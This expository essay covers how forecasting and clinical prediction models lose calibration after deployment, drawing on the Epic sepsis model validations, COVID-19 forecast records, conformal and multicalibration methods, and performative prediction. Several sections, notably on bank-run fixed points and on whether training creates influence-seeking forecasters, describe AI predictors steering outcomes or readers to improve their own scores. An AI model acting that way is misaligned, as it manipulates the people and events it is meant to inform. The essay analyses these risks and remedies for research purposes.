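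In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing matters. They scored the original model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and varied only which of its predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
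| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the AUC is no better than chance, and flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as anyone else in the hospital. The first row looks impressive mainly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already recognised the illness. Earlier predictions also have less data behind them, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, the last row is the relevant one for a tool meant to warn doctors about cases they haven't noticed.

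The original model's main failure at Michigan was that it couldn't distinguish early enough between patients who would develop sepsis and those who wouldn't. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites several outside validations that found its calibration was also poor. A hospital could have discovered both problems before relying on the alerts by running the model without showing them to clinicians, then comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. For that comparison, the hospital would have had to choose a clinical definition of sepsis and ignore any score that came after treatment began.

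Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that AUCs in outside tests of the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, correcting for the base rate would not be enough.

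Epic defended the original model by comparing it with simpler checklists that hospitals already used. According to the company's own analysis, reported in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the model caught more cases than one common checklist while raising alerts for 27% fewer patients. That comparison is fair for a hospital choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that either gives accurate probabilities or warns doctors in time.

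### The revised version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that uses a different definition of sepsis, the international consensus standard Sepsis-3. Each hospital can also adjust it to local records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it before turning it on. For each health system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

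| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up. On the same patients, the original version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did nearly as well when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. They found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

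Even when the model ranks patients well within each hospital, the same score means different things at different hospitals. Michigan needs an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

The result also depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. The AUCs in the table use one result per hospital stay, but a nurse sees one score at a time and wants to know what will happen in the next few hours. When each score was judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold preceded sepsis. Staff would have to investigate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

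Doctors were using the model during the test, so its alerts may have affected whom they tested and treated, and therefore who met the definition of sepsis. The overall rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

### COVID-19 forecasts at turning points

A hospital can compare a model's new patients with its old ones, but in an epidemic the process being forecast may change within weeks because of new variants, new rules or changes in people's behaviour. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a large public record of how accurate forecasts' stated uncertainty remained through such changes. Many of its forecasts simulated the spread of infection with equations or extended recent trends with standard statistics, rather than using machine learning, so the record is more about epidemic forecasting in general than about AI.

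*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows the coverage of some models' intervals in the 50 states. The last column compares their weighted interval scores (lower is better) with that of a simple baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay at their latest level and based its uncertainty on past changes.

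| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Score relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of all eligible models | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 41% | 84% | 0.75 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

The baseline was fairly well calibrated but much less informative than the USC model. The USC model's intervals were far too narrow, but its score was still 25% better than the baseline's because its central forecasts were much closer to the truth. Wider intervals would have improved its score further. The UCLA model's intervals were so narrow that it scored worse than the baseline overall.

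The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes on average, but their coverage varied widely between waves. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida that Cramer and colleagues examined, they contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but they were very wide. Models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling.

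COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths, because a rise in cases gives advance warning of deaths but has few early signs of its own. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Coverage of the 95% intervals was highest when cases were at a low point and dropped below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In the last case forecasts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention posted, in December 2021, the reported numbers fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every lead time.

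The models also did poorly at distinguishing the phases of a wave. Forecasts of a clear rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, when cases were about to stop rising. In rising and falling phases, most teams did worse than a baseline that predicted no change, because the baseline's forecasts were less certain. The ensemble beat the baseline on average in every phase, so its forecasts were still informative even when its intervals were too narrow.

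Choosing the weeks by what happened in them, which raises the forecaster's dilemma, explains only part of the poor coverage during surges. An ideal forecaster's 95% intervals miss 5% of outcomes in the long run. Even if all those misses fell in growth phases, coverage there could drop below 50% only if growth phases made up less than a tenth of the record. Most teams' coverage was also too low over the whole period, where no weeks were singled out afterwards. Still, the millions of forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one national wave can make forecasts fail in thousands of counties at once.

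A test on earlier waves could have revealed some of this overconfidence. To avoid the dilemma, the test would have had to score separately the weeks in which cases were already rising when the forecast was made. There was little history to use in mid-2020, and no past data contained the Omicron variant. By November 2020, however, the problem was already visible in the live forecasts. The ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained fewer than half of the outcomes across the states and territories. That was 13 months before the CDC stopped posting the forecasts.

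At least one entry, LNQ-ens1, did much better. It combined three machine-learning models, and it had close to the right coverage in every phase for which it submitted forecasts and the best scores on most measures. But its forecasts ended in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron, which were two of the hardest periods. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports another success, with a method that compares recent case numbers with a library of simulated outbreaks. Its intervals had roughly the right coverage across all states and lead times of one to four weeks, although the widest ones were slightly too narrow. This was a retrospective test, and the overall average doesn't show how the method did at turning points.

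### Is local adjustment a sign of failure?

One could object that this account treats a routine step in using a model as a failure. In the base-rate example, the model had learned which patients were more likely to be ill, and the second hospital needed only one local number to turn its scores into correct probabilities. Epic designed its revised model to be adjusted in this way, and all four health systems adjusted it before using it. On this view, a model that arrives with the wrong probabilities hasn't failed but still needs to be fitted to local data.

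This argument is persuasive when a model ranks patients well and the difference between hospitals is stable, but it has practical limits. Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly start using sepsis models without checking them locally, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original version. Their study also can't show how much the local adjustment helped, because no site ran the new model without it.

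Recalibration cannot add information that a model lacks. At Michigan, the original Epic model's scores from before treatment began had almost no relation to which patients would get sepsis. Correctly recalibrating those scores would have given nearly every patient the base rate of about 5%. Those forecasts would have been calibrated but useless as warnings.

Adjustment also relies on past outcomes. A hospital can use last year's patients if this year's are similar. In an epidemic, the outcome of a four-week forecast is known only four weeks later. By then, a growing wave may have peaked, and intervals widened for the growth phase may no longer be the right width.

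## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome?

The proof that proper scores reward honesty assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. This holds for a forecast of rain, but a published forecast that a bank will collapse may lead its customers to withdraw their money. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a lender judges an applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a distribution shift that the model itself causes.

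Even an arbitrary forecast can change the outcome. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people played five rounds of a game in which they could take either one box or two. An AI system predicted each choice, but for some players it predicted "two" every time. Its accuracy rose over the rounds because those players took two boxes more often, so someone who looked only at its record would have thought it was improving. When it always predicted "one", its accuracy stayed about the same.

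### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run then becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. If the forecast is 0%, the chance is 10%, and if it is 100%, the chance is 90%. A forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. The only fixed point here is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
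|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence and minimises its loss will forecast 0% or 100%. Both forecasts are false, and the score does not favour the one that saves the bank.

The expected loss is the sum of entropy and divergence. A forecaster can normally reduce only the divergence, by being honest, but here it can also reduce the entropy by pushing the outcome towards certainty. Moving the forecast from 50% to 0% adds 0.01 of divergence but removes 0.16 of entropy. The logarithmic score rules out a forecast of 0% but has the same defect. Its best reports are about 4% and 96%, which lead to runs about 13% and 87% of the time, respectively.

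### What is known about proper scores in this setting

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that cases like the bank run are common. They proved that for every strictly proper score and every fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, people could react in a way that makes some other report score better, even if there is no other fixed point. They also proved that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the report with the best score is almost never a fixed point, excluding reports of exactly 0% or 100%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper scores can reward manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts, and constructed scores that avoid this in a version of the model with audits.

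The size of the error depends on how strongly people react. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound becomes

error ≤ influence × |p − 0.5|,

where the influence is how many percentage points the event's probability moves for each point in the forecast. Suppose a forecast p of a fuel shortage makes the chance of a shortage 0.24 + 0.2p, because some drivers fill their tanks early. The fixed point is 30%, but the report with the best expected score is about 23%, after which the chance is about 29%. With an influence of 0.2, the error can reach ten percentage points if the fixed point is near 0% or 100%.

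For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed scores that bring the error as close to zero as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is below a known limit. The penalty for the same mistake must then vary enormously from one probability to another. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% and a few cents for one near 50%, and a model trained on such a score might learn little about probabilities near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

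There may also be more than one honest forecast. In another bank-run example from the same paper, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster limited to honest reports would never choose 60% and would be indifferent between 10%, which leaves the bank fairly safe, and 90%, which makes a run probable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI would in effect be free to choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of self-consistent answers instead, which leaves the choice to people but gives them a less definite forecast.

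### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to break the link between influence and score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that only answers questions and works as follows:

1. The system gives its forecast.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to hide the forecast from everyone.
3. If the forecast is hidden, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper score.
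4. If it isn't, people read the forecast, but the system gets no score for it.

If a forecast is scored only when nobody reads it, the system can't improve its score by influencing readers. It does best by giving the probability that the event would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

That may not be the probability people want. If the chance of a bank run is 20% when there is no forecast, the system will forecast 20%, but publishing that forecast raises the chance to 26%. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a correct forecast of a company's profit raised that profit by 30%. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones.

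The method also requires questions whose outcomes a machine can determine. When a forecast is hidden, nobody may ask a second system the same question, because the first system would then be predicting a world in which people read the second system's answer. The system learns only from hidden forecasts, so someone must occasionally withhold a forecast that could have been useful. Withholding a forecast of company profits is tolerable, but doing so for a hurricane is much harder to defend.

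### Forecasts for each possible action

Another approach is to forecast the outcome under each action people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No single forecast can then be right, because officials will prevent the outbreak if the forecast is high and the outbreak will happen if it is low. But a forecast of 100% without distancing and 0% with it is correct whatever the officials do.

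Making a forecast conditional on an action works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through that action. A forecast of a bank run "if the regulator guarantees deposits" still alarms customers who read it, so the regulator would have to keep it private or include the customers' reactions in the conditions.

Conditional forecasts also create an incentive to lie, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the doctor chooses the better treatment, whose result is harder to predict. If the forecaster instead says 20% for the better treatment, the doctor chooses the worse one, so the false forecast is never tested and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19.

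Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best. The known ways round the result each give up something:

- **Choose at random.** If every action has some chance of being taken, the score can be divided by that chance, so that a lie about an unlikely action still carries its full expected penalty. But a doctor can't give a few patients a treatment that looks much worse just to keep a forecaster honest.
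- **Pay for results.** A forecaster whose reward rises with the benefit to the patient has no reason to steer the doctor towards a worse treatment. Someone then has to put a number on every outcome, which is difficult when an action affects many people in different ways.
- **Score only the divergence.** Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the part of the loss that reflects how predictable the event was. If n cases had the same forecast p and action, and the event happened in a share o of them, the score is (o − p)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1). This is the reliability term of Murphy's split, with a correction for chance.

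Scoring the divergence would also solve the original bank-run problem. The expected score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 0.01 for 0% or 100%, so the forecaster does best by giving the honest forecast. If there are several fixed points, all of them score zero, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer a predictable one. But the method requires repeated, comparable cases with the same forecast, so it could work for common treatments but would be hard to apply to wars.

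### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) keeps the conditional forecasts but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's final score is its own proper score minus the average of the others', so the final scores sum to zero. Making the event more predictable raises all the proper scores equally, which leaves the final scores unchanged.

In the treatment example, suppose the doctor acts on the most favourable forecast for each treatment, and both forecasters tie by falsely saying 20% for the better one. If one of them switches to an honest 50%, the doctor chooses the better treatment. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.25, which is 0.09 better than its rival's 0.34. Exaggerating the forecast for the worse treatment fails for a similar reason, because the doctor would then choose that treatment and an honest rival would score better.

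Hudson proved that under this arrangement the doctor chooses the best action in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report. The forecasters then report honestly on the chosen action, though they may not on the others. Hudson also proved that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only such a zero-sum score can achieve this.

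The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the true probabilities. Real systems will have different information, and a doctor who always believes the more favourable forecast may then follow whichever system is mistakenly more optimistic. Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately took account of how each forecast would affect the user's choice. Models trained this way on the logarithmic score alone became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions taken but worse at predicting the outcomes of actions in general, and they steered the user towards predictable choices. The user's results soon stopped improving. Models trained the same way on the zero-sum score avoided these problems, even when two versions of a model gave different forecasts. The results are promising, but the simulation is far simpler than any hospital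 or market.

### Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine

A forecast can do harm even if the forecaster has no incentive to influence anyone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

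This can look like success. Suppose half the patients have one kind of tumour and half have the other, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

The model now ranks patients better because its use has increased the difference between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well, even though one in five patients with fast-growing tumours has died for lack of treatment.

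A calibration check would at first detect the problem, because the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survive. But hospitals often respond to such a gap by retraining the model. A model fitted to the new records would predict 30%, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 30% would survive. The forecast has become a fixed point, so the model can stay calibrated indefinitely while its use continues to harm patients. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same concern more generally. It describes predictors that influence outcomes and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from those outcomes, and asks whether such predictors are valuable.

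van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a related result. If a model is calibrated both on records from before its introduction and on those from after it, then it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that improves care should therefore lose some of its original calibration. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, the predictions will turn out too high. The AUC may fall as well, and a hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

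The proofs cover only a simple setting, in which the model splits patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Even outside that setting, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without a model to learn whether it helps, ideally by giving randomly chosen clinicians access to it. Predicting survival separately with and without treatment also helps, because a single prediction reflects both the patient's illness and the hospital's past treatment decisions.

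### Does training create forecasters that seek influence?

The radiotherapy model affects patients, but its training didn't reward it for doing so. It learned from old records, and changing its weights could not change outcomes that had already happened. A forecaster that seeks influence, by contrast, would choose its forecasts partly for their effect on the outcome.

In the bank run example, a forecast of 40% makes the chance of a run 42%. Ordinary training treats outcomes as given, so it moves the forecast up towards 42%. Training that also accounted for the forecast's effect would move it down towards 0%, where the expected loss is lower. Starting from 0%, repeated ordinary retraining gives forecasts of 10%, 18% and 24%, reaches about 45% after ten rounds and approaches the honest forecast of 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a fixed point like this if the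 loss is suitably curved and people don't react too strongly to the forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that the fixed point can have the highest loss, as it does here. That isn't a defect if the forecaster is meant to be honest, because its forecast at that point matches the chance of a run.

Most current forecasting systems, including language models trained by reinforcement learning, learn from past events. For example, Turtel and colleagues rewarded language models with proper scores on questions whose answers were already known. This training does not directly reward a model for influencing events.

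The incentive can return through the way developers choose between models. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a task in which a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Models trained in the ordinary way did not learn to exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then trained many models side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Some of these models learned to make the less accurate prediction, although the loss function was the same. Each training step used only the loss from the current round, but the selection favoured models whose earlier predictions had made later rounds easier.

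Moving the models between separate copies of the task removed the effect, because a model no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. This didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. These are toy experiments, so they show that selection can create the incentive, but not how often it does in practice. A company that releases several versions of a forecaster and keeps the one with the best live record selects in a similar way, but more slowly.

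Hudson lists other routes. A model might learn to search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or it might learn from past data to aim for a good score and then pursue that aim where it can affect the result. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry about language models in particular. They argue that a model may pick up human drives by learning to imitate human writing, and that training on people's approval rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. On this view, a language model could bring a tendency to influence people into its forecasting, even if its forecasting training gave it no reason to.

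Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor only on a fixed set of data, so that the effects of its published answers never influence its training or the choice of its successor. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof assumes that dangerous predictors are initially rare and that nothing in the training favours them. They also give only a list of requirements for one part of the design, a system for separating facts from people's claims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more doubtful about a related idea, a predictor that ignores the consequences of its own predictions. It argues that a prediction can affect its outcome through too many channels to list, including other AI systems that try to guess the prediction, and that developers have little control over how a model learns to reason about them.

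For today's forecasters, the evidence suggests that the main thing to watch is how developers select models. Refitting a model to new outcomes moves its forecasts towards a fixed point, where they are honest but can still be harmful, as in the radiotherapy example. If developers instead choose the version with the lowest loss on events that its own forecasts affected, they favour versions that make the world easier to predict.

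## What can keep forecasts reliable after deployment?

Most methods for restoring calibration use outcomes observed after deployment to correct later forecasts. They differ in how closely new cases must resemble old ones. Each comes with a guarantee, but a forecaster can satisfy it and still be useless.

### Recalibrating on recent outcomes

The simplest remedy is to refit a correction regularly. For example, each month the hospital could collect its latest forecasts and outcomes, fit a rule that turns stated probabilities into observed frequencies, and apply it to the next month's patients. The rule may be isotonic regression, temperature scaling or Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of each forecast's odds by one fitted number and adds another. If the hospital fits the rule on enough patients, and the new patients resemble them, the corrected forecasts will be close to calibrated.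 They can still be useless, as they would have been for the original Epic sepsis model at Michigan.

Choosing how much past data to use when correcting forecasts is hard. Suppose 200 patients a month get a forecast of about 20%. The standard error of the observed frequency is about 2.8 percentage points with one month of data and 0.9 with ten. But if a new treatment is lowering the risk by one point a month, a ten-month average is about five points too high. If the event is death within six months, the newest usable records are also six months old, which adds another six points of error whatever window the hospital chooses.

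Financial forecasting models are easier to refit because outcomes come quickly. In a test on historical data, *Algorithmic Monitoring* (Schmitt, 2026) estimated the probability of stress in the US stock market one month ahead, refitting the model at each date on all the data available by then. Using all past data keeps the model stable, but it adapts slowly if markets change.

Missing outcomes can do more damage than late ones. Suppose 1,000 patients get a correct forecast of 20%, but 60 of the 200 who fall ill go to other hospitals. The records show only 140 cases, so recalibration lowers the forecast to 14%. The error can also grow with each refit. If doctors order the confirming test only for patients with high scores, almost no low-scoring patients will have a recorded illness, and each refit will push their scores lower. Testing a random tenth of the low-scoring patients, and counting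 each tested patient ten times, would remove this bias, but the extra tests would cost money.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Recalibrating on all patients together can leave errors in particular groups, such as the younger and older patients in the earlier example. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, a stronger requirement that forecasts be calibrated within every group on a long list. The groups may overlap, so one patient can belong to the groups for women, smokers and people over 70.

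The multicalibration algorithm looks for a group and a range of forecasts in which outcomes differ from forecasts on average, then shifts those forecasts by the difference. It repeats the search after each correction because a correction for older patients may make forecasts for smokers too high or too low on average. The process eventually ends because correcting a gap of size d in a share s of the cases lowers the Brier score by s × d². If every correction removes a gap of at least five percentage points in at least 1% of cases, a model that starts with a score of 0.16 needs at most 6,400 corrections. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that any model can therefore become multicalibrated without its squared error rising.

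Multicalibration can still allow large errors for small groups. A common version of the definition sets one tolerance for all groups and weights each group's error by its size. With a tolerance of 0.005, forecasts for a group that makes up 1% of patients could be off by 50 percentage points. Multicalibrated forecasts can also leave out useful information. A model that predicts the base rate for each combination of age, sex and smoking status is multicalibrated for those groups, even if it ignores every laboratory result.

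Whether multicalibration post-processing helps depends on the starting model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested models ranging from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Models that were already calibrated tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too, while post-processing could improve poorly calibrated ones. Sometimes ordinary recalibration was enough. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some of these benchmarks, isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than setting aside part of the data for a multicalibration correction.

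The largest deployment is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used there, which finds the groups automatically. It fits a series of small decision trees to correct the model's errors, using the features of each case and the model's current forecast. It repeats this with the corrected forecasts and stops when the logarithmic score on held-out data no longer improves. The table shows how much four methods reduced multicalibration error on 11 public datasets. For the right-hand column, the 2018 algorithm and DFMC, another method based on decision trees, were given the groups, but MCGrad was not.

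| Method | Average reduction, large set of generated groups | Average reduction, groups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| DFMC | 12% | 51% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

In live tests at Meta, MCGrad beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison on 120 production models, it improved the logarithmic score for 88.7% of them and the expected calibration error (ECE) for 86%. Some of this gain comes from extra information rather than calibration within groups. For one model, a measure of how well it ranked cases rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Platt scaling could not have achieved this because it normally leaves the ranking unchanged.

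The failures matter more for high-stakes use. ECE rose by at least 8% for the worst tenth of the 120 models, and at least 26% for the worst tenth of 65 models in a later period. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in setting up the data. In some cases the training and test data clearly came from different populations, as also happens when a hospital uses a model built elsewhere.

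### Intervals from past errors

For a forecast of a quantity, conformal prediction turns any model's past errors into an interval. Suppose a model forecasts a maximum temperature of 20°C, and its errors on nine earlier days that played no part in its training were

0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.8°C.

If the new day is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the interval from 16.2°C to 23.8°C has a 90% chance of containing the temperature.

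For n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position n(1 − α), rounded up, as the half-width. If there are no ties, the coverage is that position divided by n + 1. With a 90% target and ten errors, the method uses the ninth error, so coverage is only 9/11, or 82%. Using position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, avoids the shortfall.

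The proof assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. It doesn't require normally distributed data or any assumption about the model. A change of season, hospital or virus breaks exchangeability.

Even when cases are exchangeable, the coverage is an average over all of them. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1°C on calm days and 3°C on stormy days, with equal numbers of each. Intervals that have the same width every day and 90% coverage overall will contain the temperature on nearly all calm days but only 80% of stormy ones. Dividing each error by the model's estimate of the spread before ranking it reduces this problem if the estimate is good. Coverage also doesn't require skill. A program that gives an interval containing every temperature nine times out of ten, and an empty interval otherwise,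 has 90% coverage.

### Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the intervals after every outcome. Let α be the target share of misses, such as 10%, and let αₜ be the share used to set the interval at time t. If the interval misses, errₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

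αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ sets the size of the steps. With a γ of 0.005, which they used in their tests, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval. A success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

Whatever the data, after T outcomes the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The bound holds because αₜ can't drift far. Once αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite, so the next outcome can't miss and αₜ has to rise again. With a γ of 0.005 and a starting value of 10%, the bound is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 outcomes, or about 50 years of daily forecasts, to reach one percentage point. A γ of 0.05 cuts this to 1,900 outcomes but makes the interval widths vary much more. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it holds only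 on average over the stream of data.

Coverage can therefore meet its target over a long period even if the intervals miss repeatedly during a crisis. Suppose αₜ is 10% when a crisis begins, and every error during the crisis is larger than any in the record used to set the widths. The intervals miss 23 times in a row before αₜ falls below zero. If the crisis then ends and the next 207 intervals, most of them wider than necessary, all contain the outcome, coverage over the 230 days is exactly 90%. If the crisis continues, the method settles into a cycle of nine infinite intervals followed by one miss, which also gives 90% coverage. Adding the new errors to the record shortens the run of misses but can't prevent the first ones.

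The method did well when Gibbs and Candès tested it on past data. They forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and showed detailed results for four on which fixed intervals had clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, fixed intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while adaptive ones continued to contain the actual volatility close to 90% of the time. But these figures are averages over two years of trading, so a run of 23 misses would lower them by less than five points.

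They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, forecasting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. The fixed intervals' coverage fell sharply whenever a new time zone began to report, while the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed near 90%. In both tests, the method received each outcome before making the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès left open how to handle delayed outcomes, such as those of a four-week epidemic forecast.

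### Calibration without knowledge

Probabilities can also be calibrated without any assumption about the data, but only if the forecaster randomizes its forecasts. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster that follows a fixed rule will then be badly miscalibrated. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) traces this argument to Oakes, who showed that no fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes.

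Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts chooses the outcomes. The adversary must choose each outcome without seeing the latest random draw. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result couldn't be true.

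Hart's short proof treats forecasting as a game:

1. The forecaster wants a small calibration error after a fixed number of days, and an opponent who chooses the weather wants a large one. Forecasts come from a limited list, so both players have finitely many strategies.
2. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, it could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest value on the list. Over enough days the error would be small.
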